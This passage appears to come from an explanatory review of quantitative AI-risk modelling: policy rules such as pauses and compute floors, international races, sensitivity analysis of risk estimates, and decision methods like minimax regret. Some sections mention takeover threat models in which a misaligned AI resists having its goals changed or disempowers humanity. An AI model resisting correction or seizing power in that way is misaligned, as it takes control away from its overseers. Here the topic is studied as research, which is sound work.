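| None | 50.0% | 60.7% | 50.0% (14 months) | Development never finishes |

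If all the danger is transition hazard and nobody learns anything, neither rule changes the risk. If all the danger is state hazard, development can continue only as fast as new knowledge offsets the growing danger of the models. Without new knowledge, development stops at x = 1/4, and the existing model then adds a risk of about 21 percent a year while it stays in use.

The pause gives a lower risk than the ceiling in almost every case, because all of its delay comes at x = 1/4 and the knowledge gained then lowers the risk from that point on. Part of the gap in the transition-hazard columns arises because the pause delays development by 12 months, while the ceiling delays it by 8 to 10 months when research is productive. A ceiling that developers prepared for would do better than this one, as in the learn-then-replay plan.

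### Lower starting estimates

Gan also reran the scenario at lower starting risks, Samotsvety's 25 percent and the surveys' 5 to 10 percent. The required productivity stayed at 0.57 and 0.69 because the matching ceiling falls with the starting risk, from 0.049 a month to 0.010 at 25 percent and 0.002 at 5 percent. A regulator who kept the 0.049 ceiling at these lower risks would be making a much weaker commitment.

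If the whole hazard falls in proportion, each rule removes the same share of cumulative hazard as before. The next table uses this to convert the results for the main scenario.

| Rule | Starting risk 75% | Starting risk 25% | Starting risk 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 16.4% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Pause with safety research | 20.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Safety floor | 45.9% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Pause, all computing power to customers | 62.7% | 18.5% | 3.6% |
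| Risk ceiling | 64.5% | 19.3% | 3.8% |
| Lag on research models | 68.2% | 21.2% | 4.1% |

The ranking of the rules stays the same, but the gap between the best and worst shrinks from 52 points to about 3.5. This conversion assumes that safety research is equally productive in the less dangerous world, which may not be true. If the starting risk is low because safety problems are easy to solve, research would remove the hazard faster.

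### When a rival keeps going

The 12-month deadline is a simple stand-in for a competitor. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the competitor is a second country that starts six months behind and does not slow down. Its capability grows through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. The spread of ideas closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. The follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate, and its models add to the global hazard.

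A ceiling or a lag on research models then lowers the leader's own risk but raises the risk for the world. Both rules slow the leader late in the period, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period, so the follower has less chance to catch up at that level. In the worked example's terms, the maximum effect E is positive for the leader's country and negative for the world. That country's government would judge the policy a success if it estimated only the risk from its own developers.

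In the model, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if only the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and to 27 percent if both countries do. The follower's participation therefore adds little to a 12-month pause, but a longer pause depends on it because the follower catches up with a halted leader after 12 months.

These figures depend heavily on when the danger ends. With a 24-month pause by both countries, the risk is 7 percent if all danger ends when the first country completes the period, for example because it can then protect everyone. If each country's danger lasts until it finishes, the risk is 79 percent. This gap of 72 percentage points is larger than the gap between any two of the six rules in the main scenario.

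A pause by agreement may also stop working before its planned end. Computing power keeps growing while both countries wait, so either could advance faster by cheating. The time the follower would need to catch a halted leader falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. That leaves the other country less time to detect cheating and respond, so deterrence needs more monitoring. With the paper's assumed values for winning, surviving and monitoring, both countries prefer to cooperate until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, they prefer to cooperate until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, they never do. No evidence supports the values assumed for winning and surviving, so these dates show only the direction of the effect. They suggest that modellers should give an international pause an end date that depends on the cost of monitoring.

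### Other forms of the hazard

In Gan's model, regulators can lower the hazard only by allowing time for research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let society reduce it directly by spending money. In Growiec and Prettner's notation, their formula is

hazard = m × C^ε × z^β.

C is total consumption, z is the share of output that society consumes instead of spending on safety, and m, ε and β are constants. The share spent on safety, 1 − z, is the strength of the response. With β = 1, spending a fifth of output on safety removes a fifth of the hazard, and with β = 2 it removes 36 percent. Spending all output on safety would remove the whole hazard, so E is 1. Extinction is avoidable in the long run only if z falls towards zero fast enough. The formula has no lag, so society gets the full benefit as soon as it spends the money.

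Growiec and Prettner consider a case in which people cannot respond after an AI takeover, because a misaligned system would not let them change its goals, so the only decision is whether to build the technology. They ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for faster economic growth, under four forms of the hazard. The table shows their answers for an economy that grows by 30 percent a year after a takeover and a planner who discounts the future by 3 percent a year. The parameter θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At θ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. Above 1, welfare approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

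| Form of the hazard | Accepted if θ = 1 | Accepted if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction at once, with some probability | Up to 45% | Up to 0.28% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | No sooner than 42 years | No sooner than 196 years |
| Hazard that levels off at a maximum | Up to 1.7% a year | Up to 0.009% a year |
| Hazard that rises steadily as consumption grows | A rise of up to 0.026 points a year | Almost none |

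The form of the hazard matters, but risk aversion, θ, matters far more. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which most estimates of individual risk aversion support. But they warn that nobody knows whether people weigh extinction as they weigh ordinary financial risks. They also note that a few political leaders or company heads will probably make the decision, and they may tolerate much more risk than the average person.

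The size of the policy response in such models therefore depends on the planner's preferences as well as the danger. Two planners who agree completely about the hazard can choose opposite policies, one building the technology and the other refusing to. A forecaster who uses an optimal-policy model to predict what governments will do assumes that governments share the planner's θ.

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) models the danger from engineered viruses as a single jump in annual risk at some future date, and examines whether faster science is still worth having. Here too, the answer depends largely on whose extinction forecasts are used, because the biosecurity experts' estimates of annual extinction risk were about 140 times the superforecasters'. No choice of policy rule in Gan's main scenario changes the risk by such a large factor.

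### How much weight the figures can bear

Gan's papers are single-author working papers from late 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports checking all of it. The general results follow from the equations, and anyone can verify them. They include the findings that a fixed division of computing power fixes the dates and that slowing down without learning adds state hazard. The percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments and on assumed values such as the tenfold speed-up in research.

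When Gan repeated the main calculations with a full-speed period of 36 months instead of 18, nearly every comparison kept the same direction. The exception was the ceiling with half-productive research, which left the risk almost unchanged instead of raising it by 6.6 points. Learn-then-replay reduced the five-year value of services by 43 percent instead of 13.

The rules also differ in what a regulator has to observe, and the model assumes perfect observation. For a pause, inspectors have to verify that nobody is training or improving models. For compute floors, they have to tell safety research from capability research, which the AI Futures Project considers difficult. A developer could label capability work as safety work, and the floors would then lose much of their advantage. For a ceiling, assessors would have to estimate the hazard, which nobody can measure.

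In the main paper, developers always obey the rule. In the earlier example of a developer that keeps its promise with a probability of one half, the chance of noncompliance alone raised the risk from 20.2 to about 36 percent. If a developer is equally likely to obey compute floors, where the risk is 16.4 percent, or to go at full speed, the average risk is 45.7 percent, almost the same as the 45.9 percent under a safety floor that the developer always obeys. A rule that is much weaker under full compliance can therefore be as good as a stronger one if it is easier to enforce.

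## Finding which assumptions dominate an estimate

An AI risk estimate that includes a policy response has many uncertain inputs, such as the response's trigger, lag and maximum effect, and the chance that developers comply. Researchers can't study all of them at once, so they need to know which ones contribute most to the uncertainty in the result. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, from sensitivity analysis, which then divides that uncertainty among the inputs.

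### Changing one input at a time

The most common method holds every input at a baseline value, changes one, records the result, puts it back and moves on to the next. The table does this for three inputs of the worked example. The baseline is a step response with a margin of two doublings and a maximum effect of 0.9. (All figures from the worked example in this section are illustrative.)

| Single change from the baseline | Risk | Rise from 20.2% |
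|---|---|---|
| Saturating response (n = 1) instead of a step | 27.4% | 7.2 points |
| E = 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 35.2% | 15.0 points |
| No margin instead of two doublings | 50.0% | 29.8 points |

If all three inputs change together, the risk is 44.4 percent. Adding the three rises to the baseline would instead give 72 percent, which is impossible here because the risk with no response at all is 50 percent.

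The method's results also depend on the baseline. A modeller who starts from a step response with no margin would conclude that E is irrelevant, because lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 does not change the estimate. A response that begins as the risky period ends removes no hazard, however effective it is.

Saltelli and colleagues explain the problem geometrically. With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the faces of the cube but never its corners, so every point tested lies inside a sphere that fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the sphere fills about 0.25% of the space. The corners include the cases where several things go wrong together, such as a late response that is also weak and that developers ignore.

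Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from many disciplines and found that many did not explore their inputs properly. One reason is that results are easy to interpret when only one input changes at a time. Modellers also trust their baseline, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. Another reason is that a thorough analysis may give an inconveniently wide range of results.

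### Dividing up the variance

Global methods move all the inputs together. The best known uses variance, the average squared distance of the results from their mean, and takes its name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. It gives each input two indices:

first-order index = Var(E[P | input]) / Var(P)

total index = E[Var(P | all other inputs)] / Var(P)

In these formulas, E[ ] means an average. To calculate an input's first-order index, a modeller fixes the input at one value, averages the risk over everything else, and repeats this for each of the input's values. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance in risk. It equals the fraction by which researchers would expect the total variance to fall if they learned the input's true value.

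To find an input's total index, the modeller fixes every other input and measures how much the risk still varies. The total index includes interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For three independent inputs, *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) gives the total index of input 1 as S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃. S₁ is the first-order index, and the other terms are the shares of variance that arise only when input 1 acts together with input 2, with input 3, or with both.

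According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), the first-order index ranks inputs by how much they contribute on their own, which helps in deciding what to research first. The total index identifies inputs that a modeller can safely fix, because an input with a total index of zero has no influence. An input with a first-order index of zero may still matter through interactions.

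A modeller can include the shape of a response, even though it is not a number, by treating it as a discrete variable and giving each possible shape a probability. This works because both formulas need only averages and variances over cases. *Global sensitivity analysis in probabilistic graphical models* (2021) applies the same formulas to models in which every variable is discrete.

### Eight cases by hand

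Suppose the response is either a step or a saturating curve with n = 1, the margin is either two doublings or zero, and E is either 0.9 or 0.5. The two options for each are equally likely and the three choices are independent, so there are eight equally likely cases.

For both shapes, the cumulative hazard is ln 2 × (1 − E × A), where A is the average strength of the response over x from 0 to 1. For the step, A is 0.75 with a margin of two doublings and 0 with no margin. For the saturating curve with trigger c,

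A = 1 − c × ln((1 + c)/c),

which is 0.598 when c = 1/4 (two doublings) and 0.307 when c = 1 (no margin).

| Shape | Margin in doublings | E | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 2 | 0.9 | 20.2% |
| Step | 2 | 0.5 | 35.2% |
| Step | 0 | 0.9 | 50.0% |
| Step | 0 | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Saturating | 2 | 0.9 | 27.4% |
| Saturating | 2 | 0.5 | 38.5% |
| Saturating | 0 | 0.9 | 39.5% |
| Saturating | 0 | 0.5 | 44.4% |

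The indices follow in four steps.

1. The mean risk is 38.1 percent. The average squared distance from it is 96.1, so the standard deviation is 9.8 percentage points.
2. The four cases with a margin of two doublings average 30.3 percent, and the four with no margin average 46.0 percent. Each average is about 7.83 points from the mean, so their variance is 7.83², or 61.3. The first-order index of the margin is 61.3/96.1, or 64 percent.
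3. The same calculation for E gives averages of 34.3 and 42.0 percent and an index of 16 percent. For the shape, the averages are 38.8 and 37.4 percent, and the index is 0.5 percent.
4. For the total index of the shape, pair the cases that differ only in shape. Replacing the step with the saturating curve changes the risk by +7.2, +3.3, −10.5 and −5.6 points in the four pairs. Two equally likely values that lie d apart have a variance of d²/4. The average of the four variances is 12.9, and 12.9/96.1 is 13 percent.

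| Input | First-order index | Total index | Change in risk when the input switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (2 to 0 doublings) | 64% | 84% | +5.9 to +29.8 points |
| Maximum effect (0.9 to 0.5) | 16% | 24% | 0 to +15.0 points |
| Shape (step to saturating) | 0.5% | 13% | −10.5 to +7.2 points |

The shape of the response affects the estimate almost entirely through its interaction with the margin. As in the earlier comparisons, the saturating curve gives a higher risk than the step when the margin is two doublings and a lower risk when there is no margin. These differences nearly cancel in the average, so the first-order index is close to zero, and learning only the shape would barely reduce uncertainty about the risk. But if the margin is already known to be two doublings and E to be 0.9, the shape changes the estimate by seven points.

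The first-order indices add up to about 80 percent. Of the other 20 percent, the interaction between shape and margin accounts for 11.6 points and the interaction between margin and E for 7.3. Nearly all of the rest comes from the interaction of all three.

The index for the shape also depends on matching the two curves at half strength. Scaling the saturating curve up to reach full strength, as in the earlier comparison, would remove almost all of the seven-point difference.

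### The ranking depends on the ranges

The margin ranks first here because the example allows it to fall to zero. If the two possible margins are three and two doublings, and nothing else changes, the first-order index is 79 percent for E, 11 percent for the shape and 7 percent for the margin. E also ranks first if the original values stay the same but a margin of zero has only a one-in-ten chance. The indices are then 52 percent for E, 32 percent for the margin and 6 percent for the shape.

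The risk with no response, which the example holds fixed, could matter more than any of these inputs. If that risk is equally likely to be 50 or 5 percent, it alone accounts for 86 percent of the variance, and everything involving the response accounts for the other 14 percent. This is partly because variance in percentage points gives little weight to cases where all the risks are low, no matter how large a share of the risk the response removes.

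*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) points out that a modeller has to choose a probability distribution for every input before calculating any index. An engineer may have measurements of a part's strength to base the distribution on, but nobody has comparable data on how soon governments would respond to dangerous AI. An index of 84 percent for the margin therefore reflects the modeller's uncertainty about the margin as much as the margin's effect on the risk. Researchers in other fields have tried to address this by calculating the indices under several distributions and seeing which inputs stay important in all of them. Saltelli and colleagues also want analysts to check whether someone has widened or narrowed the ranges to get a more welcome answer.

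### Screening larger models

Eight cases are enough for this example, but a realistic model might have dozens of inputs. Estimating the Sobol' indices by random sampling takes roughly N × (k + 2) model runs, where k is the number of inputs and N the number of samples. With ten inputs and 1,000 samples, that is 12,000 runs. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) identifies the number of runs required as the drawback of variance-based methods.

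A method that the statistician Max Morris published in 1991 needs fewer runs and can identify the unimportant inputs first. It starts from a random combination of inputs, changes one input by a fixed step, and records the change in the result divided by the size of the step. It then changes the next input without resetting the previous one, and continues until every input has changed once. With ten inputs, one path takes 11 runs, and 20 paths from different starting points take 220.

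The modeller then averages the sizes of the changes for each input. In the eight cases, the average size is 15.7 points for the margin, 7.8 for E and 6.7 for the shape, which ranks the inputs in the same order as the total indices. Averaging the signed changes would give only −1.4 for the shape, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel. If the changes for one input vary widely, that is a sign that it interacts with other inputs or has a nonlinear effect. The Morris method moves one input at a time, but Saltelli and colleagues count it as a global method because it does so from many starting points.

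Another way to save time is to fit a fast approximation to the model and analyze that instead, which is the subject of *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026). Most AI risk models don't need either shortcut yet, because they consist of a few equations or a product of probabilities that a computer can run thousands of times in seconds.

### Uncertain probabilities in Carlsmith's argument

The health economist Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow, applied uncertainty analysis to Carlsmith's premises in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay first written in 2022. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk and asked them for the probabilities of six steps, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been invented. The average answers multiply to 18.7 percent. When Bates asked directly for the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, the average answer was 23.2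 percent.

Bates then drew one answer at random for each of the six steps, possibly each from a different person, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have found no alien civilisations. About half of the results were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent of them were 50 percent or higher. The headline figure of 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back. The ordinary mean was 9.65 percent.

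The results cluster near zero because a high probability on one step can't offset a low probability on another. If four steps each have a probability of 60 percent and a fifth has 10 percent, the product is about 1.3 percent, and it stays there even if the sixth step is certain.

Bates also separated the simulated worlds with a risk below 3 percent from those above 35 percent and compared the answers behind them. This is a sensitivity analysis similar to Monte Carlo filtering, which Saltelli and colleagues list among the global methods. Apart from the chance that someone deliberately tells an AI to cause a catastrophe, the most informative step was whether a misaligned AI's power would grow until it disempowered humanity. That step also explains most of the gap between the 14 self-described experts, whose average answer was 75.9 percent, and the full group, whose average was 57.0 percent.

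### Which average matters for a decision

Critics replied that the ordinary mean is the right figure for decisions. One gave the example of two coins, one fair and the other equally likely to land heads 2 or 98 percent of the time. A player wins only if both land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent. The ordinary mean is 25 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 percent. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet is worth $5 on average, but someone who used the 9 percent figure would wrongly turn it down.

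This objection is correct for anyone who has to act before finding out whether they are in a low-risk or a high-risk world. Bates answered that the distribution matters more than either average, because the two worlds call for different strategies and funders should pay to find out which one we live in. That is a good reason to value information about the risk, but it does not make 1.6 percent the probability of catastrophe.

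Randomly mixing different people's answers is a separate problem. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps 10 percent and another gives each 99 percent. Multiplying each person's answers gives almost zero and about 94 percent, with a mean of 47 percent. Drawing each step from either person at random gives a mean of only 2.6 percent, because few draws take all six answers from the pessimist. The same dependence problem affected Carlsmith's multiplication. In Bates's data, the mean of the respondents' own products was about 17.3 percent, compared with 9.65 percent after mixing, though missing answers may explain some of that gap. Bates accepted that correlation was the essay's main weakness, but found only modest correlations between most of the steps.

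The headline figure also depends on a few extreme answers. It rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent when Bates, at a reader's suggestion, dropped the highest and lowest 10 percent of answers to each question. The essay won a third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest on AI risk, but the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

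The essay varied society's response only as part of a single probability. Respondents who doubted that humanity could contain an AI may have expected slow governments, ineffective safeguards or a very capable AI, and the survey can't distinguish these reasons. This matters because, as one critic noted, splitting the future into safe and dangerous worlds helps in choosing an action only if the action can't move us from one to the other. If the worlds differ because governments respond well in some and badly in others, work to improve the response could turn a dangerous world into a safe one.

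### Adding dates to the argument

In 2023 Bates wrote a second essay, on structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about which events a model should include and how they are connected. Carlsmith's argument has a deadline of 2070 but no dates for the individual steps, so it can't show whether a solution to the alignment problem would arrive before a catastrophe. Bates turned the premises into a race between a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, and an unrelated disaster. He simulated the race thousands of times with dates drawn from the survey answers and counted how often each outcome came first.

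Bates kept the probabilities of the steps fixed at their averages to isolate the effect of the model's structure, and the risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. About a fifth of respondents expected alignment to be solved before a catastrophe. A model that uses only medians leaves them out, because the median date for solving alignment was 2060 and the median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057.

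Part of the fall in AI risk occurred because a nuclear war or a totalitarian government came first in some runs, so humanity was no safer overall. The risk from out-of-control AI was also about half as large when AGI arrived in 2070 instead of 2024, because researchers had more time to solve alignment.

In the worked example's terms, the solution to alignment acts like a step response with E = 1 that arrives on an uncertain date. It isn't a policy response, because the date doesn't depend on incidents, capability thresholds or anything else that governments or developers might react to. Bates acknowledges that neither this model nor Carlsmith's accounts for governments speeding up or slowing down funding for alignment research in response to AI risk. If rising danger brought more funding, the solution would arrive sooner in the most dangerous worlds, and the risk would be lower than 6.7 percent.

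The first essay varied the probabilities within one structure, and the second varied the structure with the probabilities fixed. Like changing one input at a time, this misses interactions between the structure and the probabilities. A combined analysis could treat the structure as an input with several settings, as the eight cases do with the shape of the response, and draw the probabilities at random under each setting. It could also add the trigger and lag of a policy response as inputs.

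Even such an analysis would cover only the inputs the modeller thought to include, because a missing input cannot contribute any variance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a particular problem for AI, since nobody has yet imagined many of the possible catastrophes. It suggests that one group write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, with scenarios such as a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive material. The case for using this method on AI rests on a mathematical model, not a trial. Modellers of policy response could use such scenarios to work out which signals a government would see, and whether it would see any before the damage became irreversible.

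## Averaging over models or choosing a policy that works in all of them

Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain inputs researchers should study, but people have to make estimates and decisions before that research is finished. A forecaster who states one probability of catastrophe has to combine the possible values of every input. A regulator choosing between rules only needs to know enough to tell which is better.

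Suppose a regulator can adopt a sharp rule (the step response) or a gradual one (the saturating response with n = 1). The lag will be either zero or two hazard doublings, and the regulator doesn't know which. In the worked example, the sharp rule leaves a risk of 20.2 percent with no lag and 50.0 percent with a lag of two doublings, while the gradual rule leaves 27.4 and 39.5 percent. These figures, like the others computed from the example in this section, are illustrative. Neither rule is better in both cases, so the choice depends on how the regulator handles uncertainty about the lag.

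### Averaging over models

Bayesian model averaging treats each possible case as a model, gives it a weight, and averages the predictions:

P(catastrophe | data) = Σₖ P(catastrophe | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ | data).

The weight P(Mₖ | data) is the probability that model Mₖ is correct given the evidence. Bayes' rule calculates it from a prior weight P(Mₖ), which the modeller chooses before seeing the evidence:

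P(Mₖ | data) = P(data | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ) / Σⱼ [P(data | Mⱼ) × P(Mⱼ)].

A model gains weight if the evidence was more likely under that model than under the others.

If the long lag has probability p, the average risk in percent is 20.2 + 29.8p under the sharp rule and 27.4 + 12.1p under the gradual one. The two are equal when p is about 0.41, and the sharp rule has the lower average risk when p is below that.

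*Policy Evaluation in Uncertain Economic Environments* (Brock, Durlauf and West, 2003) recommends averaging over models because uncertainty about which model is right is an important part of evaluating a policy. *Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation* (2004), by the same three economists, applies this method to simple rules for setting interest rates. The Taylor rule, which sets the rate from inflation and output, performed fairly well, although rules that also use past interest rates may stabilise the economy better.

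Economists can weight their models with decades of data, but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and the absence of one so far is weak evidence about which model is right. Suppose one model gives a 75 percent risk with no response, another gives 5 percent, and both start with equal weight. If there has been no catastrophe by x = 1/16, four doublings before the end, the weight on the 75 percent model falls only to 48 percent. Under the sharp rule, the same evidence can't distinguish between the two lags, because the hazard is identical until x = 1/4.

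Weights for the lags therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as how long earlier laws took to take effect. Suppose a law takes effect quickly with probability 0.8 if the lag is short and 0.3 if it is long. If the two lags start out equally likely, seeing one law take effect quickly lowers the probability of a long lag to 27 percent, and seeing one take effect slowly raises it to 78 percent. Either observation would be enough to decide the regulator's choice. But the 0.8 and 0.3 are guesses, and a law on hiring software may be a poor guide to an emergency law on dangerous models.

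Modellers also can't weight a model that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, discuss a study of American monetary policy that treated the central bank as averaging over three theories of the economy from 1960 onwards. Two of the theories did not exist in 1960, but the study gave each of those two a prior weight of 1 percent.

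### Minimax and minimax regret

Minimax does not require weights on the models. The regulator finds the highest risk each rule could leave, which is 50.0 percent for the sharp rule and 39.5 percent for the gradual one, and chooses the gradual rule because its highest risk is lower.

Minimax regret compares each rule with the best choice the regulator could have made knowing the lag.

1. For each lag, find the lower risk. It is 20.2 percent with no lag and 39.5 percent with the long one.
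2. Subtract that figure from each rule's risk. The difference is the regret. The sharp rule has a regret of zero with no lag and 10.5 points with the long lag. The gradual rule has 7.2 points and zero.
3. Take each rule's largest regret, which is 10.5 points for the sharp rule and 7.2 for the gradual one.
4. Choose the rule with the smaller figure, again the gradual one.

Minimax and minimax regret can favour different rules. Suppose the regulator also considers a case in which developers ignore any rule, so the risk is 50 percent whatever the regulator does. The worst risk is then 50 percent under both rules, so minimax gives no reason to prefer either. Minimax regret still favours the gradual rule, because neither rule causes any regret in the new case. Minimax regret seems better suited to AI risk, where it is hard to exclude a case in which no policy works.

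DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, used minimax regret to choose a path for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. They combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent, to make 42 cases. The discount rate sets how much less a future cost counts than a present one. They compared 43 policies, the best one for each case plus doing nothing. A policy's regret in a case was how much more it cost, in climate damage and emission cuts, than the best policy for that case. The analysis pointed to a fairly low discount rate of 2 percent, and the chosen policy kept warming below 2°C under most of the cost and damage assumptions.

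People disagree about the discount rate partly because they disagree about how much the welfare of later generations should count. DeCanio and his colleagues used minimax regret, which let them include that disagreement without assigning a probability to each moral view. A model of AI policy could treat planners' different attitudes to extinction risk in the same way.

### Uncertainty that does not change the choice

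An input can account for most of the variance in an estimate and hardly affect the decision. In one of the earlier calculations, the risk with no response accounted for 86 percent of the variance. When that risk is 50 percent, the sharp rule is better on average if the probability of the long lag is below 41 percent. That threshold falls to 34 percent when the risk is 5 percent and rises to 49 percent when it is 75 percent. The gradual rule minimizes maximum regret at all three starting risks.

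Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, found a similar pattern in a model of AI development. A regulator commits to a fixed division of computing power between customers, capability research and safety research before learning how safety research works. The division cannot delay development by more than 12 months or reduce the services customers receive during the risky period by more than 11.5 percent compared with full-speed development. Gan considered 13 versions of safety research and chose the division with the smallest maximum regret across them.

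In the ten versions where safety research does not also advance capability, the chosen division came within 0.15 percentage points of what a regulator who knew the correct version could have achieved. In the other three, safety research speeds up capability research, which changes how much delay and lost service a division causes. The largest regret in these three was 4.9 or 5.9 points, depending on whether customers could use the computing power that capability research frees at the end. In the 5.9-point case, finding out whether safety research advances capability would remove the regret. Finding out whether safety research is productive would not reduce the maximum regret, although productivity strongly affects the level of risk.

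A policy with low regret can still leave a high risk. If customers could use the freed computing power, even a regulator who knew that the main version was correct would face a risk of 57.7 percent under the best fixed division that meets this limit on lost services. Gan tested only a grid of fixed divisions, so a rule outside it might do better.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making. Analysts simulate each proposed policy in many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it misses a stated goal. They then revise the policy to remove the weakness and test it again. Decision makers weigh the trade-offs that remain.

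In the worked example, the sharp rule keeps risk below 40 percent for lags of up to 1.5 doublings, and the gradual rule does so for lags of up to 2.1. If the goal is 25 percent, the sharp rule meets it only for lags of up to about half a doubling, and the gradual rule misses it even with no lag. Which rule does better therefore depends on the goal, but both miss either goal when the lag is long.

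Moving the sharp rule's trigger from x = 1/4 to x = 1/8 lowers its risk to 13.7 percent with no lag and 31.7 percent with the long lag. Both risks are lower than the gradual rule's, and they would still be lower if the gradual rule also moved one doubling earlier, which would leave it with risks of 21.4 and 33.8 percent. The regulator then doesn't need to know how likely the long lag is to choose between the rules, but the earlier trigger makes the restrictions last longer and causes more false alarms.

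### When the developer knows more than the regulator

Worst-case methods can also deal with uncertainty about what a developer will learn. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model a regulator and a developer who start with the same belief about whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. The developer learns more in private as it develops the technology, and the regulator does not know what the developer might learn or how quickly. Development is irreversible. When both hold the same belief, the developer wants at least as much development as the regulator does, for example because other people would suffer part of the harm.

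The regulator chooses a tax schedule φ, which sets how much the developer pays if it stops at each level of development. For each schedule, the regulator finds the learning process that gives the lowest expected value of V + φ, where V is the regulator's own payoff from the technology. The regulator picks the schedule for which this lowest value is highest, which makes the choice robust to the learning process.

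Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed tax combined with a hard quota achieves this. The tax equals what the developer would expect to gain by developing up to the quota without learning anything. Learning can only increase that gain, so the developer always takes part and the regulator always collects the tax. Development below the quota incurs no further tax. If bad news makes the developer want to stop, it does, and the more cautious regulator would want the same. The quota limits a developer that is optimistic enough to continue but not optimistic enough for the regulator to agree.

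A case based on one of the paper's examples shows why the quota matters. Suppose the developer gains one unit per level of development if the technology is beneficial and loses one unit per level if it is harmful. The regulator has the same payoffs, except for an extra loss in the harmful case that grows with the square of the level. With no rule, a developer that is 51 percent sure of a benefit would continue indefinitely. A tax of 0.2 units per level raises the confidence it needs to 60 percent, but a developer that is 61 percent sure would still never stop, even though the regulator's expected loss eventually outgrows the tax.

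In the general model, the worst learning process under such a tax is one where bad news could arrive at any time, and the developer becomes just confident enough to continue when it doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, since people become more optimistic as long as no disaster happens. A tax that rises steeply enough can provide protection similar to a quota's. If the regulator also learns, the best quota changes with the regulator's belief.

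Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning by waiting as well as by developing, because some side effects appear only with time. The best rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the developer can scale up the technology by each date. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly, and changes as the regulator learns. There is no tax, because the regulator in this paper does not count revenue as a benefit.

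The proof compares the speed limit with direct control. No rule can guarantee more than direct control, because the developer might know only what the regulator knows, and in that case no rule could do better. The speed limit guarantees at least as much as direct control. A better-informed developer may go slower than the limit, but it is keener on the technology than the regulator, so its reasons for slowing down would persuade the regulator too. The result holds for any way the developer might learn and for a wide range of preferences.

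If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only robust rule that is time-consistent. This means that, whatever has happened so far, the regulator can't switch to a rule that does at least as well in every case and better in some. This is useful for AI policy, where governments and developers have already revised several commitments. But time consistency covers only the incentives in the model, and a new government with different aims could still drop the limit.

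These results are robust only to uncertainty about what the developer learns and, in some versions, what it wants. The regulator still needs a probability that the technology is harmful, because the quota or speed limit depends on it. The models also assume a single developer that has no rivals and obeys the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. In June 2026, they judged that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI training runs had been premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, though they also noted that scaling had taught people a lot. In their earlier paper's worst case, the developer continues on the same kind of evidence, an absence of harm so far.

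### Objections to averaging

The main objection to averaging is that the weights may be arbitrary. DeCanio and colleagues report that climate scientists have no generally accepted way to weight their models. There is no compelling reason to weight them equally, and a model that reproduces past data well may not predict the future climate well.

With equal weights, the choice of rule also depends on how many models of each kind people have built. If the regulator's advisers have one model with no lag and one with a long lag, the average risk is 35.1 percent under the sharp rule and 33.4 percent under the gradual one. If they add a second model with no lag, the averages become 30.1 and 31.4 percent, so the sharp rule now has the lower average. Duplicating a model doesn't change the worst risk or the largest regret.

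Averaging can also hide disagreement, just as a single probability for society's response can.

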